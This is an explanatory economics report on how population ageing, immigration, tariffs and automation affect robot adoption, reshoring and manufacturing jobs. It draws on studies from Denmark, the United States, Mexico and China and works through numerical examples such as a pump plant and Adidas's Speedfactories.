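Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries installed more robots even within the same industry. The large car industries in Germany and South Korea therefore don't fully explain the link between ageing and robots, even though car plants use many robots whatever the age of the local population. The finding also held when they controlled for each country's initial number of robots and the size of its manufacturing sector, although the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth.

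Exports are harder to rule out as an explanation for the link between ageing and robots. A country that sells cars and machinery to the world needs more factories than its own population would support, and it has to match foreign competitors on quality and cost. Comparing a country with itself in different periods removes the effect of any permanent strength in exporting, but not the effect of an export boom that happened to coincide with faster ageing. South Korea is an obvious candidate for such a coincidence, since it was ageing and adding robots faster than any other country in the study, but the link holds without it.

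Ageing countries imported relatively more robots, automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but not relatively more computers or manual machine tools. This is some of the best evidence that firms were trying to replace production workers. Ageing might also make machines cheaper to finance, because people often save more as they approach retirement, which can lower interest rates. But cheaper loans should encourage firms to buy all kinds of equipment, not just the kinds that automate production.

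Acemoglu and Restrepo also found more robot adoption in countries whose labour laws and unions probably raise the cost of employing people, but controlling for these institutions didn't change the estimated effect of ageing.

### Why China automated so fast

China had 2,027,000 factory robots in 2024, about twice as many as three years earlier, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Ageing can explain only a small part of this increase. An extra million robots is about 8 for every thousand of China's roughly 122 million manufacturing workers. If a 10-point rise in the ageing measure leads to 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, the measure would have had to rise by about 50 points in three years, nearly the 51 points expected in Germany over 35 years. Including workers in mining, construction and utilities, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, would make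 the required rise smaller, but still far too large for three years.

Low robot prices and subsidies can make automation worthwhile even where wages are low. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits the growth in China's robot installations to the national robotics strategy the country began ten years ago. Chinese suppliers now provide 55% of the robots installed there. But government support for domestic robot makers can't be the only reason for the growth, because installations of foreign robots rose by 27% in 2025, while those of Chinese robots rose by only 15%.

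Growing industries also need new production lines, which are easier to automate than old ones. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms installed 44% more.

The IFR expects labour shortages to keep increasing China's demand for robots. But it forecasts that growth will slow from 20% in 2025 to an average of 5 to 10% a year until 2029, even though the workforce will keep ageing.

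## Immigration or automation: what does a country gain and give up?

Immigration can change the number of workers in a town within a few years, whereas ageing takes decades. If scarce labour leads firms to automate, they should buy fewer machines where migrants have recently arrived. Studies from Denmark, the United States and Germany mostly find this pattern. Whether automation is a better choice for the country than immigration still depends on whose income counts.

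### Danish firms and their new neighbours

A simple comparison of towns could mislead. Migrants tend to go where jobs are plentiful, and firms there may also be buying robots because business is good. Denmark allows a better comparison because, between 1986 and 1998, its government assigned refugees to municipalities without considering their skills, their wishes or the local economy. Later arrivals often settled near people from the same country.

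Mann and Pozzoli (2022), in *Automation and Low-Skill Labor*, used this history in a shift-share design, which combines national changes with each area's earlier make-up. Suppose one town had 2% of Denmark's Somali migrants in 1993 and another had 0.5%. If 10,000 more Somalis moved to Denmark, the method would predict 200 new arrivals in the first town and 50 in the second. The prediction depends on events abroad and where migrants lived in 1993, before robots were common, not on what local employers wanted later.

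The study followed about 3,000 firms with more than 50 employees from 1995 to 2019. The researchers used customs records to identify firms that imported robots, leaving out distributors and integrators, which buy robots for other firms. The customs categories also include some machines that aren't robots, but the result held with a narrower definition.

Non-Western migrants, who in this study include eastern Europeans, rose from about 1.5% of workers in Denmark to almost 8%. An increase of one percentage point in their share in a municipality made a firm there 7% less likely to adopt robots, so about 93 firms adopted them for every 100 that otherwise would have. The share of firms using robots still rose from 6% to 20% over the same years, so immigration slowed automation but did not come close to stopping it.

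Wages help explain the result. A larger share of migrants lowered the pay of low-skilled workers, which made robots less worthwhile. Danish collective agreements limit how far pay can fall, so Mann and Pozzoli think the effect on robot adoption could be larger in other countries.

The effect of immigration on robot use also depends on which migrants a country admits. The non-Western migrants in the data were 35 years old on average, five years younger than native workers, and 36% had not completed secondary school, compared with 22% of natives. The published version of the study, *Robots and Immigration* (2024), lists prime age and low skill among the traits that make migrants easiest to substitute for robots. Admitting maintenance technicians might instead increase robot use, since plants need them to keep robots running.

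The result covers the whole private sector, but manufacturers imported about half of the robots. A third of manufacturers used robots, compared with about 5% of service firms.

### Metal plants and patents

Mann and Pozzoli knew of only one earlier study specifically on immigration and the adoption of automation, by the economist Ethan Lewis (2011). Lewis used surveys of American plants that made metal products and equipment in the 1980s and early 1990s. He found that plants adopted less automation relative to their output where immigration had increased the supply of the least educated workers fastest.

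Plants in these cities had started with similar plans to automate, so they probably weren't just more old-fashioned than plants elsewhere. Lewis's study is the most direct evidence on factories, though the machines it covers are now more than 30 years old.

Alexander Danzer and co-authors (2020) studied how immigration affects invention. In the 1990s and 2000s, the German government assigned ethnic Germans from the former Soviet Union to particular regions. Regions that received more low-skilled resettlers later produced fewer automation patents, and the difference was mostly in industries that employed many low-skilled workers.

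Like the evidence on ageing and patents, this supports Vance's claim about innovation only for inventions that save labour.

### When the braceros left

The end of the bracero programme shows what happened when a government sent migrants away, the reverse of the arrivals studied in Denmark and Germany. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, usually for six weeks to six months. In its later years the programme supplied almost half a million farm workers a year.

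President Kennedy's administration made braceros less attractive to hire in 1962 by sharply raising the wage farmers had to pay them. President Johnson's administration ended the programme on the last day of 1964. Both administrations wanted to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. The labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, declared success because farm wages had risen in 1965, but he didn't check whether they had also risen in states that had never had braceros.

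In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) used archival records to compare states by how many braceros each had employed. The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, while others lost none. Farm wages and the employment of domestic workers followed similar paths in both groups before and after 1964.

After losing the braceros, farmers adopted machines where suitable ones existed and otherwise changed what they grew. They didn't hire many Americans, unauthorised Mexicans or other foreigners as replacements. Clemens and colleagues can't rule out a small effect on wages, but they reject the rise that a standard model would predict if farmers had kept the same methods and crops.

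A machine can put a ceiling on wages. Suppose a farmer pays pickers $9 an hour and a harvester can do the same work for $10. If half the pickers leave, the farmer might raise pay to $10 for those who remain. However scarce pickers become, pay won't rise above that, because the harvester would be cheaper.

### From fields to factories

The same ceiling on pay exists for factory tasks that a robot can do. If a robot can load a machine for $26 an hour, a labour shortage won't push a loader's pay far above that. The ceiling would be higher for wiring or sewing, which robots still do badly, and pay could rise further if customers were willing to pay higher prices.

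A farmer who loses workers can switch crops but can't move the land abroad. A manufacturer can buy components from another country or close the plant, in which case many customers would buy imports instead. Where American farms responded with new machinery, manufacturers might therefore respond partly by offshoring. Factories also need people all year, and many of their workers need more training than seasonal pickers do.

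The bracero study is therefore evidence that employers look for ways round a shortage, but weaker evidence that they will choose robots. Evidence from the metal plants Lewis studied and from the Danish firms makes it more likely that factories will choose robots.

The evidence on pay is less consistent. Migrants lowered low-skilled pay in Denmark, but removing migrants didn't raise farm pay in the United States. This may be because the Danish figures include many service jobs that no machine could do, so the number of available workers affected wages more.

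### A plant with 100 empty posts

Even if migrants slow automation, a country might gain more from them than from the machines. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 vacancies, and its 1,000 workers produce goods worth $150 million a year after subtracting the cost of materials. Either 100 migrants or a set of machines could raise that output to $165 million. The machines would cost $6 million a year, including upkeep.

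| | Posts stay empty | 100 migrants | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Output | $150 million | $165 million | $165 million |
| Yearly cost of the machines | None | None | $6 million |
| Output per worker after that cost | $150,000 | $150,000 | $159,000 |

Automation does much better than immigration by this measure. But someone who cares mainly about how much the country can produce in a crisis would see no difference between the two, because total output is the same.

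Output per worker is a poor guide to living standards here because it leaves out what the employer pays the migrants. If each costs $65,000 a year, as workers did in the earlier robot example, the 100 migrants cost $6.5 million. That leaves $158.5 million for everyone already in the country, only $0.5 million less than the $159 million left if the employer uses machines instead.

Automation can be a bad investment even when it gives higher output per worker than hiring migrants. If the machines cost $14 million a year, output per worker would still be higher, at $151,000, but existing residents would have $7.5 million less than if the plant had hired migrants.

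Immigration can also lower average output per worker without making anybody less productive. If each migrant added $100,000 of output instead of $150,000, the total would be $160 million and output per worker would fall to about $145,500, even though the original 1,000 workers produced as much as before. This could explain some of the weak productivity growth in Canada and Britain that Vance blames on cheap labour, though low investment could have contributed too.

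### Whose income counts

Taxes change the result for existing residents. If taxes take 25% of what each migrant costs to employ, the government collects about $1.6 million a year from the 100 migrants, but it also has to pay for the public services they use.

The migrants also gain. If Pritchett's estimate of $15,000 a year each is right, 100 migrants gain about $1.5 million a year, and at factory pay they could gain much more. The table compares each option with leaving the posts empty and leaves out the cost of public services.

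| Whose income counts | Gain with migrants | Gain with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Existing residents, ignoring the migrants' taxes | $8.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Existing residents, including those taxes | $10.1 million | $9.0 million |
| Existing residents and migrants | $11.6 million | $9.0 million |

Existing residents would do equally well under immigration and automation if public services cost $11,250 a year per migrant. A young worker on a temporary visa might cost less than that, while a family with children at school could cost more. If the migrants' own gain is also counted, automation would be the better option only if services cost more than $26,250 a year per migrant.

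These totals don't show a conflict among residents. If competition from migrants reduced the cost of each existing worker by 2%, the 1,000 workers would lose $1.3 million a year and the plant's owners would gain the same amount. Residents as a group would be no poorer, but the workers would have good reason to prefer machines that filled only the empty posts. They might prefer even more that the posts stayed empty and the plant had to offer higher pay.

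The ranking also depends on prices. Machines that cost $8 million instead of $6 million would leave residents $1.5 million worse off than migrants would, even without counting taxes. Cheaper robots would strengthen the case for automation, and a firm that buys some now may learn to use the next ones better. Vance's argument is strongest if firms learn a lot this way and the knowledge spreads to other firms. Pritchett's is strongest if foreigners' income matters as much as natives' income, or if the machines cost only slightly less than the workers they replace.

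### More people leaving than arriving

US policy since January 2025 has sharply reduced the supply of migrants, which makes the country a new test case. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, January 2026) estimated that net migration (arrivals minus departures) was between −295,000 and −10,000 in 2025. That was probably the first time in at least half a century that net migration was negative for a year.

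The three economists have since narrowed their range for US net migration in 2025 to between −260,000 and −70,000 (Gooding, 2026, *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*). Their December update, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), projects between −890,000 and −340,000 for 2026. Most of the change between 2024 and 2025 came from arrivals, which fell from about 4.7 million to 2.6 million. Departures rose only slightly.

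Other estimates for 2025 differ widely because nobody counts everyone who leaves. The Congressional Budget Office put net migration at about +400,000. It assumed that stricter enforcement makes migrants less likely to leave voluntarily, perhaps because they fear they couldn't return. Edelberg and colleagues assumed that it makes them more likely to leave. The Census Bureau's figure of about +1.3 million, reported in CFR's *U.S. Census Detects Immigration Drop* (2026), covers the year to June 2025, which includes six months before the change of president.

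Some much lower figures come from a household survey that uses population totals projected in late 2024, so it can't show an unexpected fall in the population. If the survey finds fewer immigrants, its estimate of the US-born population rises to make up the difference. In 2025 that estimate rose by an implausible 2 million or more.

At the midpoint of the latest estimates, the US population will shrink by about 115,000 in 2026, even though births will exceed deaths by about 500,000. In *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026), Edelberg says that economic growth will now have to come from productivity. Brown adds that AI may do little for construction and elder care, where employers depend heavily on immigrants and already report shortages.

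### What immigration arrests did to jobs

The best evidence so far doesn't support Vance's September 2026 claim that deporting people who compete with Americans for jobs would raise middle-class wages. *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) uses data up to November 2025 to compare parts of the country where arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) jumped in 2025 with parts where they didn't.

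Official surveys don't record whether someone is in the country legally, so Cox and East studied foreign-born people aged 20 to 64 with no education beyond high school. They looked at four industries that employ mostly men and many unauthorised migrants: farming, construction, manufacturing and wholesale trade. About one in eight manufacturing workers is unauthorised.

Where arrests jumped, employment fell by 4% among the immigrants in this group who stayed in the country. Many were probably afraid to go to work. US-born workers in the same industries didn't take their place. Their employment rate rose by at most 0.1 percentage points, and their pay didn't increase. Among US-born men with no education beyond high school, employment fell by 1.3%. For every six likely undocumented men who stopped working, one of these US-born men lost work too.

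The two kinds of worker often do different jobs on the same project, so a builder who can't find labourers may have no work for an electrician. The effect was largest in construction, and the samples were too small to give a reliable figure for manufacturing alone.

The two groups of areas had followed similar trends before the arrests, and the results held after allowing for tariffs. A similar comparison for the start of Trump's first term found no effect, so these areas don't seem to do badly whenever he takes office.

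*Shock, awe, and economic fallout* (Escobari, Seyal and Beach, 2026), a study of payroll data, also found job losses. Employment in the 86 cities with the sharpest rise in arrests was 0.73% lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of 668,000 jobs, or 13 for each additional arrest. Customers staying at home may explain part of the loss, since employment also fell in arts and entertainment, which employs few immigrants. If some business moved from these cities to the comparison cities, the estimate would overstate the national loss.

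One of the study's examples is a meatpacking plant in Omaha, Nebraska, where ICE arrested about 70 workers in the summer of 2025. Many others then stayed home, and output fell by nearly 70%. The plant couldn't quickly replace experienced staff with Americans or machines.

Gooding reports that the Center for Immigration Studies, a research group that favours less immigration, found signs in household survey data that US-born workers were doing better as the immigrant workforce shrank. Counts of US-born workers from this data are unreliable because the survey uses fixed population totals. Unemployment rates are less affected. The recent fall in unemployment among people with only a high-school education fits the Center's view, but the slowdown in pay growth doesn't.

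### Why the early losses don't settle the argument

Cox and East measured what happened within months of a sudden rise in arrests. A firm that loses workers can cut a shift the next day, but a robot takes months to order, install and program. The same plant could lose output in the first year and replace the missing workers with new machines in the third. Danzer and co-authors found that immigration's effect on patents was strongest after about two years.

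A firm also has to believe that the shortage will last. The two-shift robot in the earlier example cost $250,000 and saved $77,500 a year. If the plant could hire migrants again at much lower wages after two years, it would have recovered only $155,000 of that cost. After the November 2026 elections, President Trump said that the deportation policy may have been "too tough" and suggested a deal with Democrats on immigration. Managers who expect such a deal have a reason to wait. The bracero programme, by contrast, ended for good, and farmers had nearly three years' warning from the first restrictions.

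Arrests also reduce spending, which weakens the case for buying a new machine. A plant that has lost customers as well as workers may not need to replace the lost labour or output. The arrests are therefore a poor test of what firms would do if the number of migrants fell gradually and demand stayed strong.

The recent rise in American robot orders can't settle the question either, because it could have other causes, such as tariff threats. A better test would compare robot purchases over several years at similar plants that had relied on migrants to different degrees.

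### Robots also change where migrants live

The number of robots firms buy depends partly on migration and also affects where migrants go. *Automation and Local Labour Markets* (Chopra and Mukherji, 2024) studies 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. It estimates each area's exposure to robots from the area's mix of industries in 1970 and the later spread of robots in each industry. It relies on the spread of robots in five European countries to exclude causes specific to the United States.

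For each extra robot per thousand workers, the low-skilled immigrant population grew by 4.45 percentage points less than the low-skilled native population. Fewer immigrants moved in from other parts of the United States, and more of those already there left. Highly skilled immigrants and natives showed no such difference.

Simple comparisons of places are also unreliable because they don't show cause and effect. An area with many robots and few migrants may have automated because it lacked workers, or it may have lost migrants because it automated. Mann and Pozzoli avoid most of this problem by using data on where migrants lived in 1993.

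When immigrants leave an area that is automating, the natives who stay face less competition for the remaining jobs. Chopra and Mukherji compared an area with a typical share of low-skilled immigrants with one where the share was lower than in three-quarters of areas. Low-skilled natives' wages fell by 0.07 percentage points less in the area with the higher share, a difference of $28 a year for someone earning $40,000.

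On average, immigrants' departure did not protect natives' employment, though it helped some manual workers in services. A country that admits fewer migrants would lose some of this protection as its factories automate, but the loss in wages would be tiny.

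## Does automation bring production home?

Robots can fill vacancies in a domestic factory without bringing any work back from abroad. For production to return, automation has to make the domestic plant cheaper than the foreign one, or narrow the cost gap enough for tariffs, delivery times or security to outweigh the remaining difference. Automation sometimes achieves this, but industries that automate also tend to grow and buy more foreign parts. In the United States, factory output rose in 2026 while spending on new factories fell.

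### What automation does to the cost gap

Suppose an American company can make a pump at home or in a country with lower wages. The table gives illustrative costs for each pump delivered to an American customer.

| Cost per pump | Home, by hand | Abroad, by hand | Home, automated | Abroad, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $36 | $12 | $12 | $4 |
| Materials and parts | $40 | $36 | $40 | $36 |
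| Machinery | $6 | $5 | $18 | $11 |
| Energy and other costs | $8 | $7 | $8 | $7 |
| Shipping and delays | $2 | $10 | $2 | $10 |
| **Total** | **$92** | **$70** | **$80** | **$68** |

If both plants make the pump by hand, it costs $22 more at home. Labour costs $24 more there, and cheaper shipping makes up for only a third of that. Automating the home plant cuts the gap to $10 and reduces labour from 39% of its costs to 15%.

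Other costs then matter more in the choice of site. If both plants automate, the foreign plant still spends $8 a pump less on labour, but it spends $8 more on shipping. It remains $12 cheaper because its machinery, parts and energy cost less. Cutting wages by 20% would save the home plant only $2.40 a pump, while buying machinery and parts at the foreign plant's prices would save it $11.

Fang and colleagues expect AI-controlled robots to take this much further. If robots can do 70% of a factory's tasks, the plant still needs parking, break rooms and shift schedules for the people who do the rest. Once robots can do nearly all the tasks (the researchers put the threshold at 90 to 98%, depending on the industry), a factory could move close to its customers or to cheap energy. Clothing factories would then have much less reason to be in Bangladesh. The researchers haven't tested this theoretical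 argument on data.

### Why the work may stay abroad

The foreign plant can buy robots too, but in the table it gains only $2 a pump because its labour costs are already low. It would gain more in a country where wages have risen or subsidies make robots cheap, as in China.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, gives two reasons why companies might still prefer to put robots in rich countries. First, if a robot costs the same everywhere, using it near the customer saves on shipping. Second, installation adds 40 to 150% to the price of a robot, and the specialists who do it are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. The second reason is less convincing for China, which already installs many robots.

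Automation can also increase imports by making the home industry grow. Suppose a company makes pumps at home, each with $20 of imported parts. If automation lets the company cut its price and sell 1.3 million pumps a year instead of 1 million, its imports of parts rise from $20 million to $26 million.

### Studies that disagree

Krenz, Prettner and Strulik (2021), in *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers*, found that within manufacturing industries, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring activity. The 3.5% is relative to the amount of reshoring, which is usually small, not to total production. Very roughly, an industry that would have moved $100 million of purchases home would move $103.5 million.

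Krenz and Strulik (2021) measure reshoring in *Quantifying reshoring at the macro‐level* as the change in the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs. If an industry buys $60 million of inputs at home and $40 million abroad, the ratio is 1.5. If it shifts $4 million of its foreign purchases home, the ratio rises to about 1.8.

The OECD study *Industrial robotics and the global organisation of production* (De Backer et al., 2018) found a weaker effect. It concluded that robots in developed economies seemed to be slowing offshoring but were not yet leading firms to bring jobs back. Its data covered only 2010 to 2014, according to *Reshoring, Robotics Rising Together, Reports OECD* (Demaitre, 2018).

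Faber looked for the effect in Mexico, where many factories assemble American parts and send the finished goods back. He compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. An area was more exposed to American robots if its export factories belonged to industries that were adopting many robots in the United States and relied heavily on imports from Mexico. To rule out causes specific to the two countries, he predicted robot adoption from adoption elsewhere in the world.

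In a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without them. This amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs across Mexico. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests that trade was the cause. But Faber notes that production could have returned to the United States, or less of it could have moved to Mexico.

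*Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020; journal version 2023) found that robots increased trade between rich and poorer countries in both directions. A 10% rise in robot density in a rich country's industry increased that industry's imports from poorer countries by 6.1% and its exports to them by 11.8%, so imports fell by 5.7% relative to exports. Most of the extra imports were parts and components.

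Trade might also affect how many robots firms buy. The three economists therefore predicted robot use from a country's initial income, the share of an industry's jobs that robots could do, and the number of robots in the world, a stand-in for their price. A direct comparison gives much smaller increases of 1.5% for imports and 4.1% for exports. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and the effect remains when the three industries that use the most robots are left out.

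### How the findings can fit together

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Suppose an industry automates and grows, and its domestic purchases rise from $60 million to $75 million while its foreign purchases rise from $40 million to $44 million. Imports have risen by 10%, as Bastos and colleagues would expect. The ratio of domestic to foreign inputs has risen from 1.5 to 1.7, which looks like reshoring, although Krenz and Strulik add conditions meant to exclude mere changes in scale. The foreign share of inputs has fallen from 40% to 37%, which looks like less offshoring. Both measures have shifted towards domestic suppliers even though foreign suppliers have lost no sales overall.

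Automation may not much change the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs. *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment* (Dijkstra and Wacker, 2025) covers 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade to 2018. Industries that adopted robots faster also grew faster, and their purchases from home and abroad increased almost equally. About a quarter of the industries came to rely more on domestic inputs, and among these, more robots went with more domestic sourcing. But their output grew only modestly, so they are unlikely to have created many jobs.

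The results also depend on which countries are studied. Mexico specialises in assembling goods for the United States, work that robots can take over. A country that supplies parts robots can't easily make may gain from the same investment in robots. According to Faber, when Bastos and colleagues looked at the United States alone, they no longer found that robots increased imports from poorer countries.

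Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, suggest another explanation, based on Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. The effect of robots depended on whether a firm had already moved work abroad:

- Firms that adopted robots before importing much from lower-income countries became more likely to start doing so. Robots had made them larger and more productive, so they could afford the cost of setting up foreign supply.
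- Firms that were already importing heavily from these countries kept buying about the same amount from them after adopting robots, but these purchases became a smaller share of their imports.

In Spain the first group had the larger effect, so robots increased imports overall. Many American companies had moved work to Mexico before they bought robots, which could explain why Faber found the opposite.

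Robots may also matter most when conditions abroad become uncertain. *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) examines how 18 developed countries responded to political and economic uncertainty in 17 developing countries between 2000 and 2014. In industries where robots could do much of the work, a typical rise in uncertainty cut purchases from developing countries by about 10%. Other industries turned more to suppliers in other rich countries.

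But the robot-friendly industries did not buy more from domestic suppliers. Faber and colleagues think that firms began making the parts themselves, though purchase data can't show this directly. If they are right, robots let a country replace foreign supplies that become unreliable, even if they don't bring much production home in normal times.

### Adidas's Speedfactories

In 2016 the German sportswear company Adidas began making running shoes in an automated plant at Ansbach in Bavaria, and in 2017 it opened another near Atlanta. It planned to make half a million pairs a year at each of these "Speedfactories" and to build more of them in western Europe, according to Fortune (2016). Thomasson reported for Reuters that Adidas wanted to deliver new styles faster and avoid rising Asian wages and shipping costs.

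Machines moulded and bonded the shoes, replacing most of the usual stitching and gluing. According to Quartz, Adidas had to adapt robots from other industries to handle shoe materials. The Ansbach plant could make a pair in a day, while production in China and Vietnam took two or three months because parts travelled between suppliers. The plant made 1,500 pairs a day with about 160 people, according to BloombergQuint's *Adidas Abandons Robotic Factory Experiment in U.S., Europe*. Faber notes that a typical shoe factory in a low-wage country employs more than 1,000.

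If each of the automated plant's 160 workers cost $65,000 a year, as in the earlier robot example, labour came to about $21 a pair. An Asian factory that needed 1,000 people for the same output, at an assumed $5,000 each, would spend $10 a pair. On these figures, the automated plant spent about twice as much on labour, even with a sixth of the workers, and it also had to pay for its robots.

In November 2019 adidas (2019) announced that both plants would stop production by April 2020. It passed the plants' methods to two Asian suppliers, saying this would make better use of existing capacity and allow a wider range of shoes. SouthGATV's *Adidas is closing hi-tech sneaker factories in Germany and the US* quotes a spokesperson as saying it made more sense to produce "where the know how and the suppliers are located". More than 90% of the company's products already came from Asia. Thomasson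 adds that the plants had proved expensive and their technology was hard to use for other products.

The two plants made only about 1 million of Adidas's roughly 400 million pairs of shoes a year, according to BSS's *Adidas shifts German, US smart factories to Asia* (2019), so they never matched the scale of its Asian suppliers. Adidas kept a site in Germany for developing and testing production methods. Adidas's experience supports Vance's point that design and production benefit from being close together, but in this case that benefit drew production towards Asia. Robots have since become better at handling soft materials, and a new attempt might need far fewer people.

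### What exporting countries lose

When work returns to a rich country, another country loses it. Faber found that job losses in Mexico were largest among men and among machine operators with little education. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) found that one more American robot per 1,000 workers, about twice the actual increase between 2004 and 2014, reduced growth in Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Unlike Faber, they found no fall in overall employment, although areas that specialised in tasks robots could do lost factory jobs.

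In *Some Brief Reflections on Digital Technologies and Economic Development* (2019), the economist Jeffrey Sachs argues that automation is closing the route by which China and South Korea began to industrialise. They exported goods that took a lot of labour to make, such as clothes, and used the income to buy machinery and educate workers. Countries that are still poor would need new exports, such as tourism, renewable energy and online services, as well as more foreign investment and aid. Sachs still expects digital technology to help the poorest countries more than it hurts them, by improving health care, education and government services.

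Bastos and colleagues are more optimistic about trade. In their simulations, robots in rich countries usually leave poorer countries better off, because factories in rich countries buy more parts from them and sell them cheaper goods. But these national gains would do little for a Mexican assembler who lost a job, and they depend on poorer countries continuing to make parts that robots can't.

### Tariffs and automation together

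In Krenz and colleagues' model, a firm chooses the cheapest of three options: workers at home, workers abroad, or robots at home. The World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019) explains that tariffs, higher foreign wages and better robots all push firms towards robots at home. Better robots increase reshoring at any tariff level, and tariffs speed it up.

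The pump shows how the two can combine. The United States charges tariffs on the value of goods before international shipping. That value is $60 if the foreign pump is made by hand and $58 if its production is automated. The table shows which source is cheaper with and without a 20% tariff.

| | No tariff | 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plant automates | Importing saves $22 | Importing saves $10 |
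| Only the home plant automates | Importing saves $10 | Home production saves $2 |
| Both plants automate | Importing saves $12 | Importing saves $0.40 |

The company needs both the tariff and automation to bring production of the pump home, so if it automates and production returns, it makes no sense to ask how much of the move is due to each.

A tariff can also raise the home plant's costs. If the 20% rate applies to the $20 of imported parts in each home-made pump, the automated home plant's cost rises from $80 to $84. Importing a finished pump made by hand costs less, at $82, so production stays abroad.

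Tariffs also have to last if they are to bring production home. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to tax imports from almost every country. The rate on many Chinese goods reached 145% in April and fell to 30% in May. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law doesn't let a president impose tariffs. Trump replaced those tariffs with a temporary one under another law, which allows at most 15% for up to 150 days unless Congress extends the period. The ruling left in place the separate national-security tariffs on goods such as steel, aluminium and cars.

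Suppose the pump company pays no tariff on its parts and has to commit to one site for years. With a lasting 20% tariff on pumps, the automated home plant saves $2 a pump compared with importing, but without the tariff it costs $10 a pump more. Home production is therefore the better choice only if the company is more than about 83% sure that the tariff will last. In the 2026 reshoring survey, 57% of companies that sell finished products named policy uncertainty as their main difficulty with US trade policy, while 15% named the effect on prices.

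### What American manufacturers have done since 2025

By the summer of 2026, spending on factory construction was 32% lower than when Trump took office (Duprey, 2026, *Trump Said He'd Rebuild America's Factories*). In August, private companies were spending at a rate of $168.2 billion a year, 19.8% less than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Factory Construction Falls as Clean-Tech Capacity Keeps Growing*). Factory spending fell again in October, while spending on data centres jumped (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

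Davies blames the fall in spending on higher inflation and Trump's erratic use of tariffs. But spending had been unusually high in 2024 because laws passed under President Biden subsidised semiconductor and clean-energy plants. It would probably have fallen as companies finished building them, whatever happened to tariffs.

Factory output, however, was 2.2% higher than a year earlier, and investment in equipment had surged, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (2026). Companies normally install machines after they finish a building, so some of this investment may be for plants they began several years ago. Some may also have gone into automating existing plants, which Davies reports companies are doing. Mike Conway, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told him that automation was becoming the norm for manufacturers that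 needed to expand.

An upgraded plant can bring production home without appearing in the construction figures. If robots let an American factory make 1,200 pumps a day instead of 1,000, the extra 200 may replace imports. Upgrading a plant is quicker than building a new one, but the existing building and layout limit how much output the company can add.

Interest in reshoring is growing faster than reshoring itself. In the survey, 36% of companies that sell finished products (only about 42 companies) said they had brought work back or were doing so, up from 29% in 2025. Among contract manufacturers, 60% said that customers who import from China or Taiwan were at least discussing how to reduce the risk, but only 19% said that customers were moving work.

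Job numbers show a similar gap between plans and results. According to McKenna, Bank of America credited reshoring and foreign investment with 2 million jobs over 15 years, half of them in the five years to 2025, although the pace had slowed since a peak in 2022. An extra million jobs would have raised factory employment by about 8%, but manufacturers employed about as many people in 2025 as in 2019. The bank's figure counts announced jobs, and other factories cut staff over the same years.

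### What caused the rise in output?

Trump's supporters credit tariffs for the recovery in manufacturing, but Lincicome (2026), in *Did Trump’s Tariffs Cause the Recent US Manufacturing Surge?*, argues that the sector has grown despite them. Data centres have contributed to the growth because they need large amounts of electrical and cooling equipment. Marketplace's *Data center construction continues to support U.S. manufacturing* (2026) reports that manufacturing was steady or growing in several parts of the country despite tariffs and high energy costs, and that data centres had helped a great deal.

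National totals can't separate the effect of automation from other causes such as tariffs. Economists could instead compare industries that face similar tariffs but differ in how much of their work robots can do. They could also compare industries that are equally suited to robots but face different tariffs. They would have to account for tariffs on parts and exclude industries that supply data centres. If automation were bringing production home, domestic factories would be taking sales from imports mainly in industries where robots can do much of the work, even those with low tariffs.

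The surge in American robot orders in the third quarter of 2026 came too late to explain much of that year's output, and demand for data centres may have caused part of it.

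## What do robots do to jobs, wages and productivity?

An automated factory needs fewer people to make each product, but it may sell more products, and its savings may create work elsewhere. Economists who measured the net effect found that robots were associated with fewer jobs in the United States, little change in Germany and more jobs in Japan. Robots usually raised output per worker, but they didn't always raise pay.

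### How a machine can destroy or create jobs

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production expands output. Their relative size depends mainly on how much money the machine saves.

Suppose a plant employs 100 people, and each makes 1,000 valves a year. A valve costs $100 to make, of which $60 pays for two hours of labour. A machine can take over a tenth of that labour, which costs $6 a valve. The plant passes on its savings to customers, and each 1% cut in price raises its sales by about 3%. Employment then changes by this factor:

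(1 − d) × (1 − s)⁻³

Here d is the share of labour that the machine takes over (0.1) and s is the proportional fall in the cost of a valve. The table leaves out the technicians who look after the machine.

| Cost of the machine per valve | Total cost per valve | Valves sold | Workers | Valves per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100.00 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $5.70 | $99.70 | 100,900 | 91 | 1,111 |
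| $4.20 | $98.20 | 105,600 | 95 | 1,111 |
| $1.00 | $95.00 | 116,600 | 105 | 1,111 |

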